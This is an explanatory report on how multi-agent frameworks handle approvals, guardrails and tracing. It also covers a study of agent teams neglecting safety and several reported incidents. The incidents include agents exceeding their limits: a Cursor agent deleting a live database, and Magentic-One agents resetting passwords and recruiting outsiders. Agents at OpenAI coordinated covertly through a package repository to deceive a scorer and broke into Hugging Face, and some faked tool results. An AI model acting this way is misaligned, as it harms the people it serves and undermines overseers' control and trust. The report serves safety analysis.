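On December 9, 2025, a Deep Agents user reported that when a subagent paused for a person's decision, the run resumed properly only if the person approved the action. Edits and rejections failed. The fault was in resuming the run, so rejected actions didn't necessarily run anyway. But if only approval works, people under time pressure will probably learn to approve.

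An older report, from January 2025, is about LangGraph's JavaScript version, where the first pause worked but the second didn't wait for the user. Chen and colleagues cite both reports as examples of confirmations in the wrong order, but neither fits that description very well, because the newer report is about answers that failed and the older one is about a pause that failed.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether either bug has been fixed. LangChain's current guide to Deep Agents describes subagents' requests as handled the same way as the main agent's, which suggests the first bug is gone, but the guide doesn't mention it. A company that relies on rejecting a subagent's calls should test every type of decision on the version it runs. The status of some related bugs is clearer. For example, LlamaIndex's maintainers have fixed one that Chen and colleagues found, in which parallel branches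 used the same key for a person's response.

Users have reported similar problems on LangChain's forum. *Interrupts on LangGraph Platform* describes a workflow that paused for input repeatedly on the developer's own machine but only once on LangChain's hosted platform. In *Second interrupt() during streaming graph doesn't emit "__interrupt__" event*, the second pause stopped the run, but no request reached the user, so the program seemed to have stalled. If the workflow makes a payment, the second failure is much safer because the run still stops. The user's own code could be the cause in either case.

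Editing an agent's tool call has also caused problems. In *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, lesong36 reported that an agent retried its original call after a person had changed it. LangChain now adds a note to the result by default, telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call. It still warns that a large edit can lead the model to run the tool more than once.

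### Mistakes that the documentation warns about

Other failures happen when the library works as described but the developer overlooks a rule. The most serious one involves conditional approval, where the developer supplies a test that decides which tool calls need a person's approval, such as payments to suppliers that aren't in the company's records. LangChain runs this test again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed from "ask" to "don't ask", the tool runs even if the person rejected the call.

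Suppose the bookkeeper proposes a payment to an unknown supplier, and the run pauses for approval. While the request waits, a colleague adds the supplier to the records. The clerk then rejects the payment because the invoice is a forgery. But the test for whether a payment needs approval runs again, and because the supplier is now known, the payment goes through despite the rejection. To prevent this, the test should depend only on details of the call itself, such as the amount, and not on records that can change.

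Sending several approval decisions together can cause a double payment. In LangChain's newer mode, each call raises its own approval request. If a clerk approves invoices 2207 and 2208 together and the second decision has an invalid format, the first payment can run while its request still appears as pending. If the clerk then approves that request again, the invoice is paid twice. LangChain recommends checking the format first or sending the decisions one at a time.

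A third mistake is to wrap a step that should pause in code that catches every exception, which is easy to do in a program that handles errors carefully. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, which is also how programs report errors, so the code catches the pause as well and LangGraph doesn't wait.

A framework can also match an approval to the wrong question. When one step asks a person several questions, LangGraph matches the answers by position. If the code skips the first question after resuming, its answer goes to the second. The default tool-call review also relies on order, since one request lists all the calls and the answers must follow the same order. In a newer mode, each answer carries the ID of its request. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. Microsoft's November release also ties each approval to the exact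 stored call.

A more robust design keeps the decision outside the agent's program. For companies with a separate approval system, LangChain recommends reading the decision from that system and treating the signal to resume only as notice that someone has returned. In a similar Microsoft example for industrial pumps, a tool checks the approval status in an external file when the workflow resumes. Requesting approval is also a tool in this example, so an agent might not ask unless code enforces it. The invoice company could guard against this by having the payment service refuse any payment without a recorded approval for the same invoice, amount and account. The service would then refuse the payment even if the pause was lost or a rejection was ignored.

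### When the person stops reading

Approval fatigue is a decline in the attention people give to requests after they have approved many harmless ones. It is hard to detect from approval rates alone. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a careful clerk approves about 99.9% of requests, which is almost the same as a clerk who approves everything. A better test is to insert requests known to be wrong and count how many the clerk rejects.

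The number of requests affects how much protection the step offers. Let N be the number of payments in a year, p the share that are bad, a the share of requests the clerk reads attentively, and c the chance of recognizing a bad payment when reading attentively. If every payment needs approval, the clerk stops

N × p × a × c

bad payments. Take 50,000 payments, of which 50 are bad, and a clerk who recognizes 90% of them when paying attention. With full attention, the clerk stops 45. If 200 requests a day reduce attentive reading to one in five, the clerk stops 9.

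Now suppose the company asks for approval only for the riskiest tenth of payments, which contains 40 of the 50 bad ones. With 20 requests a day, the clerk may be able to read them all, and would then stop 36 of the bad payments. These numbers are invented, but they show how asking less often can stop more fraud. The gain depends on whether the selection rule picks out the bad payments. An attacker who knows that payments below 1,000 euros need no approval will send invoices for 950, so the payment service still has to check the accounts for small payments.

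Repeated requests add to the clerk's load. Triedman and colleagues saw orchestrators look for ways around refusals, and an agent can do the same when a person rejects a call. By default, Deep Agents sends the model a message saying that the tool didn't run and that it shouldn't retry the call unless the user asks. Microsoft added explicit do-not-retry reasons to its code samples in November 2026 to help models avoid requesting a rejected call again. A model can ignore these messages, so code that counts rejections and ends the task after the second would protect the clerk more reliably.

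### Do agents check one another?

If people can't read everything, the team's own agents have to notice most problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. It compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models from Anthropic. The researchers chose tasks on which Shen and colleagues had already found teams to be less safe, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

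In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

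No program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 28 patients, and even without a single false alarm the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. A program can raise this score just by treating more people, so a higher score shows a more cautious choice, not necessarily a better program.

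Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the team's program had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so it missed roughly 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

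A second task shows that stronger models don't always have larger gaps between teams and single agents. The agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles, and the safety score was the share of those articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams scored only 3 points below its single agents, while the gap for the other models was 12 to 17 points. No full list could meet the stated safety goal of at most 5% misinformation, because the test set had only 45 genuine articles, so at least 5 of any 50 (10%) had to be false.

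### Why the teams did worse

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Claude also recorded whether an agent had passed the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing.

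With Mythos Preview, teams ran tests less often and noticed problems less often than single agents, and were less likely to try to fix the problems they did notice. Users usually want agents to stay within their assignments, but most programmers were assigned only one module, and none was assigned the whole program.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence.

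On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for the sepsis teams, but something else explains most of the gap on the news task.

### Which remedies worked

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained over the basic team on the sepsis task, with the single agent for comparison.

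| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety specification | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

The lead and the specification worked best together, and the combination also helped in the worst tenth of runs. With Opus 4.7, however, the team still scored about 7 points below a single agent. The lead made testing and fixing more common. The specification didn't change those rates but apparently made each programmer more cautious.

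A group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but didn't narrow it for Opus 4.6, so a company can't count on it. Reviews by separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap.

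The news task results support combining a safety lead with a specification, but not using the lead alone. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the basic team. The lead and specification together recovered 8.5 of those points, the specification alone 5.3, the group chat 4.3, and the lead alone 1.5, which could be chance. The common summary that naming a safety lead works and a group chat doesn't is therefore true of the sepsis task but not of the news task.

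In a third set of tests, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as for help evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps between team and single-agent scores to begin with. Another Claude model assigned the scores, and the study covers only Anthropic's models.

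For the invoice team, these results suggest making one agent responsible for the whole payment, from the original invoice to the bank account. That agent would need the power to stop a payment, but not to make one. The experiments don't show whether it would act quickly enough, because the safety lead had time to repair the program before anyone used it, and a bank transfer doesn't allow that time. Ordinary code would have to hold each payment until the agent finishes its check.

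### Can the record show which agent was at fault?

When a bad payment gets through, the company has to find out where the process failed. Frameworks divide a trace into spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and which operation started it. If the spans contain enough information, an investigator can follow them from the bank transfer back to the supplier's mail.

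Traces may not contain the messages that agents send each other. In November 2026, Microsoft removed the inputs, outputs and message text of workflow steps from the traces of Agent Framework's .NET version, and the option for recording sensitive data no longer restores them. The separate records of each agent's conversations can still include the text. Leaving out bank details protects suppliers' privacy, but a company that relied on the traces of workflow steps would now see only that the mail-reading agent sent something to the bookkeeping agent, not whether the amount was 1,480 or 1,840 euros. Microsoft advises companies that need the contents to record them in their own code.

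The record of approvals has gaps too. Recent versions of LangChain mark a message if a person's rejection or response produced it, but they don't mark a tool's output after an approval or an edit. An investigator couldn't tell from the message alone whether anyone had approved the payment. The company should record who decided, when, and exactly what the screen showed.

Even a complete trace is hard to interpret. Research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest action that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs for this task. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods found the right step about 15% of the time in traces of 10 steps, and almost never in traces approaching 100 steps.

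Wang and colleagues' method first has a model list every step that looks wrong, including small errors that later steps could have repaired. The model then draws a graph of which steps depended on which others and proposes a decisive error. Finally, for each step near that error, it predicts whether the run would have succeeded if everything up to that step had been corrected.

This improved accuracy in finding the faulty step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods across six models. Even if that means percentage points, a method that started at 15% accuracy would still be wrong more than three times out of four. It also needs the correct result, which a company may have for an invoice but not for an open-ended report. The 77% that Yu and colleagues reached was for the easier problem of finding the faulty agent, not the step.

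A model's opinion about who was at fault is therefore only a lead. Investigators can test it by loading the checkpoint before the suspected step, correcting the message and rerunning the remaining steps with a simulated bank. Because a model's replies vary, investigators would need to repeat both the corrected and the original run several times before drawing a conclusion.

The definition of a decisive error also fits some failures badly. If the mail reader misread the amount and the reviewer approved it without opening the invoice, correcting either step would have prevented the bad payment. Under the definition, the mail reader made the decisive error because it acted first, although the company may reasonably hold the reviewer's design responsible. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the important step was often one that no agent took. Searching for the first wrong message won't reveal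 a missing test, so investigators also need a list of the checks that should have happened.

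## What accidents have been reported in real use?

Four accidents without a human attacker have public accounts detailed enough to examine. In each case, an agent met an obstacle, such as a failed login or an impossible task, and kept trying to get past it instead of reporting that it was stuck. Only one case involved a public orchestration framework. Two involved a single agent, and the largest involved agents that were not meant to work together.

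### A team that got its account suspended

Magentic-One is a team of five agents that Microsoft researchers built with AutoGen in 2024. An orchestrator directs the other four, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code. During development and testing, which involved no customers, the agents worked inside containers, and network rules blocked some outside sites.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which a configuration mistake prevented agents from logging in to a simulated website. The agents kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In other runs, agents noticed that a simulated forum was not the real Reddit and tried to visit the real site. In a handful of cases, they tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom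 of information request to a government body.

The agents occasionally attempted recruitment until the researchers told them not to. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because people watching stepped in. The network rules kept the team off Reddit.

The team of agents already had a safeguard against getting stuck. Its orchestrator counts the turns without progress and, once the count passes two, writes a new plan and clears the other agents' memory. The task continues under the new plan, which could include a password reset after several failed logins. Fourney and colleagues don't say whether the counter contributed to that run. But when they used GPT-4o to label problems in the agents' logs, the most common problem was persisting with actions that didn't work.

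The account comes first-hand from the developers, who have little reason to invent embarrassing behavior in their own product. But it is only a paragraph long and includes no traces or count of the runs without such behavior. A fault in the deployment caused the failed login, and the agents' response came from the model and the application's prompts. Nothing in the account suggests a bug in AutoGen's code.

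Fourney and colleagues recommend giving agents as few privileges as possible and having the system pause for human input before any costly or irreversible action, such as deleting files.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and keeps its data with the hosting company Railway. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures), PocketOS was using the coding agent in the code editor Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. This was a single agent, and the public accounts mention no orchestration framework.

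Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane's account of an accident involving a Cursor agent. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the machine also held a Railway token that gave access to everything in the account, including the live database. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups PocketOS could see.

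When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. This is weak evidence of why it made the call, because a model can give a plausible explanation of its behavior whether or not the explanation is accurate. The call itself is well documented. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, reproduces the command and confirms that Railway's API carried it out immediately. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have been delayed for 48 hours, and the customer could have undone it.

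Nothing stopped the deletion, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The disruption probably lasted longer than the 30 hours given in news reports, because Crane had already described 30 hours of it in a post on April 25 and didn't announce the recovery until the next day.

No account of the PocketOS incident describes a developer connecting workflow steps wrongly, although Chen and colleagues present it as a workflow bug. The model made a bad guess, and the deployment let it act on that guess. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. Railway also contributed to the incident because its API lacked the delay that protected website users. It has since added the delay, which would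 have spared PocketOS a great deal of trouble regardless of what the model did.

The customer and the hosting company both published accounts, which agree on the deletion and the recovery. Each has an interest in who gets blamed. Crane faults Cursor and Railway, and Railway's post promotes its safer tools for agents. News coverage added mistakes. For example, Leib describes Cursor as Railway's editor, but a different company makes it.

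### A day spent on an impossible task

Devin, a commercial coding agent from Cognition, works unattended on tasks that users assign. It is a finished product rather than a framework, and the case involves a single agent.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), published by the research lab Answer.AI, reports that users asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway. Railway doesn't support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying various approaches and made up Railway features. Nothing in the product stopped the attempt on the first day. The harm was lost time, including the time users spent trying to rescue this and similar attempts.

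The account is first-hand and draws on a month of documented trials, but it describes the product as of around the start of 2025. Later retellings add claims the users didn't make. Chen and colleagues write that Devin "lacked a halting condition" and looped, using up its computing budget. The users describe a series of different attempts, which isn't necessarily a loop, and the missing condition is a guess because Devin's code isn't public.

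The distinction affects the remedy because a check for repeated tool calls would probably miss such an agent. A time limit would stop it, but would also stop long tasks that are going well. The easiest protection here would have been to check Railway's documentation before starting and to accept "this can't be done" as a valid result.

### The agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so no orchestrator or public framework coordinated them. The agents ran in OpenAI's own container system and got software packages through Artifactory, a repository made by JFrog.

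The agents could run code and install packages. They were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, and their instructions allowed them to use only the weakness named in each task. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters it uses for customers to measure what the models could do without them.

Some of the agents noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and turned it into a message board. Over several days, they used it to plan ways to cheat on the benchmark, and many then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

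The evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the widely reported scale. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 items, including about 63,000 messages, 6,000 files and some that were less clearly identified. Around 700 agents joined the attack. The counts cover the main message board from July 8 to 13, and agents also communicated elsewhere, so the true totals are somewhat higher. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

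### How they coordinated

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a larger budget took over its notes and began assigning work. While active, this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Agents developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though these didn't always work.

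Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the benchmark but would inform the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. As a result, the group reached several goals that METR believes a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a long time.

The agents' main aim was to deceive the program that scored the tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they concluded from a research paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to get around this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

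OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Both motives probably played a part, but METR concludes from the agents' recorded reasoning that learning about the scorer mattered more.

Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, after other agents on the board had approved the change. Such approval is no safeguard, because the agents that gave it had no authority to do so.

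### The harm and the response

According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published during its investigation, mentions internal datasets and credentials but not the code. It reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also misused an account and a server belonging to customers of two other companies, and later broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

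OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack while it was under way. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week later, although it had seen earlier signs of trouble.

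| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Its report mentions no response |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network and using Artifactory to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed tests on July 7 |
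| July 19 | Unusual activity in its research systems | Began to stop the tests, and on July 20 found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that the agents had used and resumed testing, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognized how important the agents' communication was. About a day later, a new message board appeared. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

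Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Training also contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using channels and systems they weren't supposed to use. It suspects that models learned the value of collaboration from an official tool for working with subagents, then looked for partners where no such tool existed. If so, developers of ordinary agent teams can't assume that agents will communicate only along the routes in the topology, because two agents could also communicate through any storage they can both read and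 write.

OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for Codex, its coding product, reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own product, and did so after the incident.

### How good the evidence is

This is by far the best documented of the four cases. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

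Their independence was limited because OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not examine the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the account of the harm relies on the two companies involved.

The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do much of the reading. They caught it making errors and, in one case, failing to make clear that an agent's behavior was deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they show that a trace is reliable only if the agents it describes cannot alter it.

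### Why few accounts may name a framework

Of these four cases, only Magentic-One provides evidence about one of the well-known orchestration frameworks. The reported $47,000 loop involved LangChain agents, but one company is the only source for its cost. The Langflow break-ins were attacks, not accidents. This list is too short to show that agent teams built on these frameworks rarely cause harm.

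Victims may not know what software was involved. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it could tell that the attacker had used an "autonomous agent framework", but not which model the agents used. A company that does know has little reason to name the library, because customers want to hear about their data and a list of components could help attackers.

Incident databases provide little information about orchestration frameworks. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* identifies the product and the model. Such entries rely on news reports, which can easily leave out an orchestration framework because it is a component inside a product. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) sorts the same case by industry, type of harm and business function, but has no category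 for the framework. Its AI-written summary reports "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery, and the entry files the case under real estate, although PocketOS serves car rental companies.

The accidents that become public are also unusual. Crane's post about the lost database drew more than 6.8 million views, but a team that pays a supplier twice and recovers the money a month later will probably never make the news. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists other cases from July and August 2026, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot went beyond the limits of tests. AI developers and specialist testers have the logs and staff to find such behavior, yet one of Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for months. An ordinary business may never find out that a mistake was made by an agent rather than a clerk.

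Fear of bad publicity can affect even a careful investigation. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

A rough calculation shows how much these filters can hide. The expected number of public reports that name a framework is

runs × accident rate × share disclosed × share that name the framework

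A framework could be involved in 100 accidents a year without any public report naming it. In a hypothetical example, agent teams built on one framework complete 10 million runs a year, and one run in 100,000 causes real harm, which makes 100 accidents. If companies disclose 5% of them and one disclosure in ten names the framework, the expected number of reports naming it is 0.5. If the accidents are independent, the chance of no such report that year is about 61%.

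The number of reported accidents is not a reliable way to compare the safety of frameworks. If two frameworks are equally safe but one is run ten times as often, it will have about ten times as many reports. Calculating an accident rate requires the total number of runs, including those that went well, and public incident reports don't include it. Even for the July incident, the public knows that about 1,200 agents joined the message board but not exactly how many OpenAI launched, because OpenAI withheld some of the figures.

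## What governance features do frameworks provide, and who must supply the rest?

Public accident reports can't show which framework is safest, so a company comparing frameworks has to look at the controls each one provides. The main candidates are LangChain with LangGraph, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is OpenAI's open-source library for building teams of agents. A developer can build a well-guarded team with any of them, but has to add or switch on most of the controls.

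### What each framework includes

In the table, "Default" means the framework applies the control unless the developer turns it off. "Available" means the framework includes the control but the developer must turn it on. "Developer" means the developer must write the control or get it elsewhere.

| Control | LangChain and LangGraph | AutoGen | Microsoft Agent Framework | CrewAI | OpenAI Agents SDK |
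|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 1.5.0 (fall 2026) and 1.2.24 (November 20, 2026) | 0.7.5 (2025) | 1.0 (April 3, 2026), with later additions | 1.x (late 2025) | 0.26.0 (November 24, 2026) |
| Tool list for each agent | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Verified identity | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Authorization of each call | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
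| Approval steps | Available | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Sandboxed execution | Available | Available | Available, as a hosted tool | Available | Available |
| Limit on steps | Default | Available | Default | Default | Default |
| Limit on spending | Developer | Available, in tokens | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Record of each run | Available | Available | Available | Available | Default |
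| Policy rules and content filters | Available | Developer | Available | Available | Available |

The CrewAI column and the step limits for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework apply to software from late 2025 and early 2026, so a developer should check them against the installed release. Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party description of the code, gives OpenAI's default as ten turns in version 0.6.0 of November 2025.

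All five frameworks let the developer insert a check before a tool runs. LangChain and Microsoft call this middleware, meaning code that runs around each step of the agent's loop. The developer must still write the check itself, such as one that compares a payment with the clerk's limit, so the rows for identity and authorization are marked "Developer" throughout. Microsoft describes security as a responsibility it shares with developers, and its framework doesn't manage authentication or encryption for outside services.

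The tool list is the only control that every framework enforces from the start. Its effectiveness depends on which tools the developer chooses, and an upgrade can change what a listed tool does. In version 0.7.0 of Deep Agents, LangChain changed the file-writing tool to overwrite an existing file instead of returning an error. The same release added a tool that can delete a directory and everything in it. It also added an allowlist for the built-in file tools, which a developer who upgrades quickly may not notice.

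### Controls that cover less than their names suggest

A guardrail in OpenAI's SDK is an automatic check that can stop a run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. In the invoice team, an input guardrail would check the clerk's harmless request to the orchestrator but not the supplier's mail, which the mail reader opens later. An output guardrail would check the closing message, "Invoice 2207 paid", after the payment has gone out.

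OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a setting that adds guardrails to every run. A run is the whole workflow, so the setting apparently doesn't extend the checks to every agent. By default, OpenAI also starts the input check alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when the check fails. A developer can make the model wait for the check, but a tool guardrail on the payment function itself would suit the invoice team better. OpenAI recommends tool guardrails for tools with side effects.

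With CrewAI's simplest approval setting, a person comments on an agent's result before the task ends, but by then the agent has already used its tools. To stop a payment, for example, the developer needs a hook that runs before the tool call.

OpenAI added sandboxes to its Agents SDK in April 2026. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) explains that separating the agent's control program from the place where model-written code runs helps keep credentials away from that code. This is an improvement for agents that write and run programs, but it doesn't protect the payment tool, which is an ordinary function that runs in the developer's own program with the developer's credentials.

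Step limits cap the number of turns, not their cost. Ten turns that each send 2,000 tokens to the model cost 6 cents at $3 per million tokens, while ten turns that each send 200,000 tokens cost $6. Nested agents widen the gap. Suppose an orchestrator calls three other agents in each of its ten turns, and each of them has its own limit of ten turns. The team can then make up to

10 + 10 × 3 × 10 = 310

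calls to the model without exceeding any limit. Microsoft Agent Framework sets no limits on the length of inputs and outputs or on the rate of requests, and Microsoft tells developers to use the limits that the model service offers. AutoGen can stop a team after a set number of tokens, which is closer to a budget, although it doesn't count what the tools themselves cost.

A time limit can even cause the harm it seems to prevent. Since version 1.2.0, LangGraph can stop a step that takes too long, though only in Python and only for asynchronous steps. It then discards whatever that attempt wrote to the shared state and applies the retry rule. If the step pays an invoice and the bank receives the payment but is slow to confirm it, a retry would pay the invoice again, and the shared state would hold no record of the earlier attempt. A developer who sets a time limit on a payment step also needs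 a one-time key that lets the bank recognize the repeat.

LangChain 1.5 includes a middleware, still in beta, that has a model classify tool calls and blocks those classified as risky. It could catch an odd payment that no rule describes. But the model doesn't check whether the clerk is allowed to make the call, so the table doesn't list this as authorization. LangChain also passes on labels that MCP servers use to mark tools as destructive, so that developers can require approval for those tools. But whoever runs the server writes the label, and a careless or hostile owner can leave it off.

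### Controls that come with a paid service

Some protections belong to a vendor's hosted service and don't come with the free library. LangChain's *Shared responsibility model* divides the work for LangSmith, the company's hosted platform. LangChain encrypts stored data, makes daily backups, hires outside auditors and fixes critical flaws in less than two weeks. The customer manages access, replaces keys and secures the machines that run the library. A company that runs everything on its own servers must also do LangChain's part. Even for paying customers, two weeks is long compared with the 20 hours attackers needed to exploit one Langflow flaw.

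In 2025, CrewAI's open-source code contained a check called HallucinationGuardrail that accepted every output and logged a message directing the user to the company's hosted service, where the real check ran. A reviewer who searched the code for guardrails would have found one that didn't work.

OpenAI's coding product Codex can review risky actions automatically, but OpenAI warns that applications built with its SDK don't inherit this review. Developers have to add their own, and OpenAI advises them to block the action if the review times out.

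Version numbers can mislead too. In April 2026, Microsoft announced version 1.0 of Agent Framework for Python and .NET and listed its patterns for connecting agents among the stable features. But the Python package for those patterns did not reach version 1.0 until July 8, according to Microsoft's developer blog. A company that wants stable software should check the version of each package it installs.

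### What AutoGen users have to decide

AutoGen is in maintenance status, but an application built on version 0.7.5 runs today just as it did last year, which makes it easy to postpone a decision. However, Microsoft may not fix the next flaw found in AutoGen.

Microsoft urges AutoGen users to move to Agent Framework and offers assistants that analyze existing code and write a step-by-step plan. But the move can remove existing controls. Tools in Agent Framework run without approval by default, so a payment tool that paused for a clerk's approval in AutoGen may no longer do so. The company using the tool should set up each approval again and test it by rejecting a payment.

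A company that stays on AutoGen needs an employee who can read security reports and patch the library. Keeping every dependency at its old version avoids unexpected changes but also preserves known flaws. Staying is easier to justify for an internal research tool with no access to money or outside mail than for the invoice team, which has access to both.

### Should the safe setting be the default?

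Framework developers argue that an application's developer should be responsible for its security because only that developer knows what the agents are for. The same command to delete old records may be routine in one company and sabotage in another. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to grant narrow permissions, to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow, and to combine several layers of defense. If a database password allows deletion, the developer should expect that the agent may delete data.

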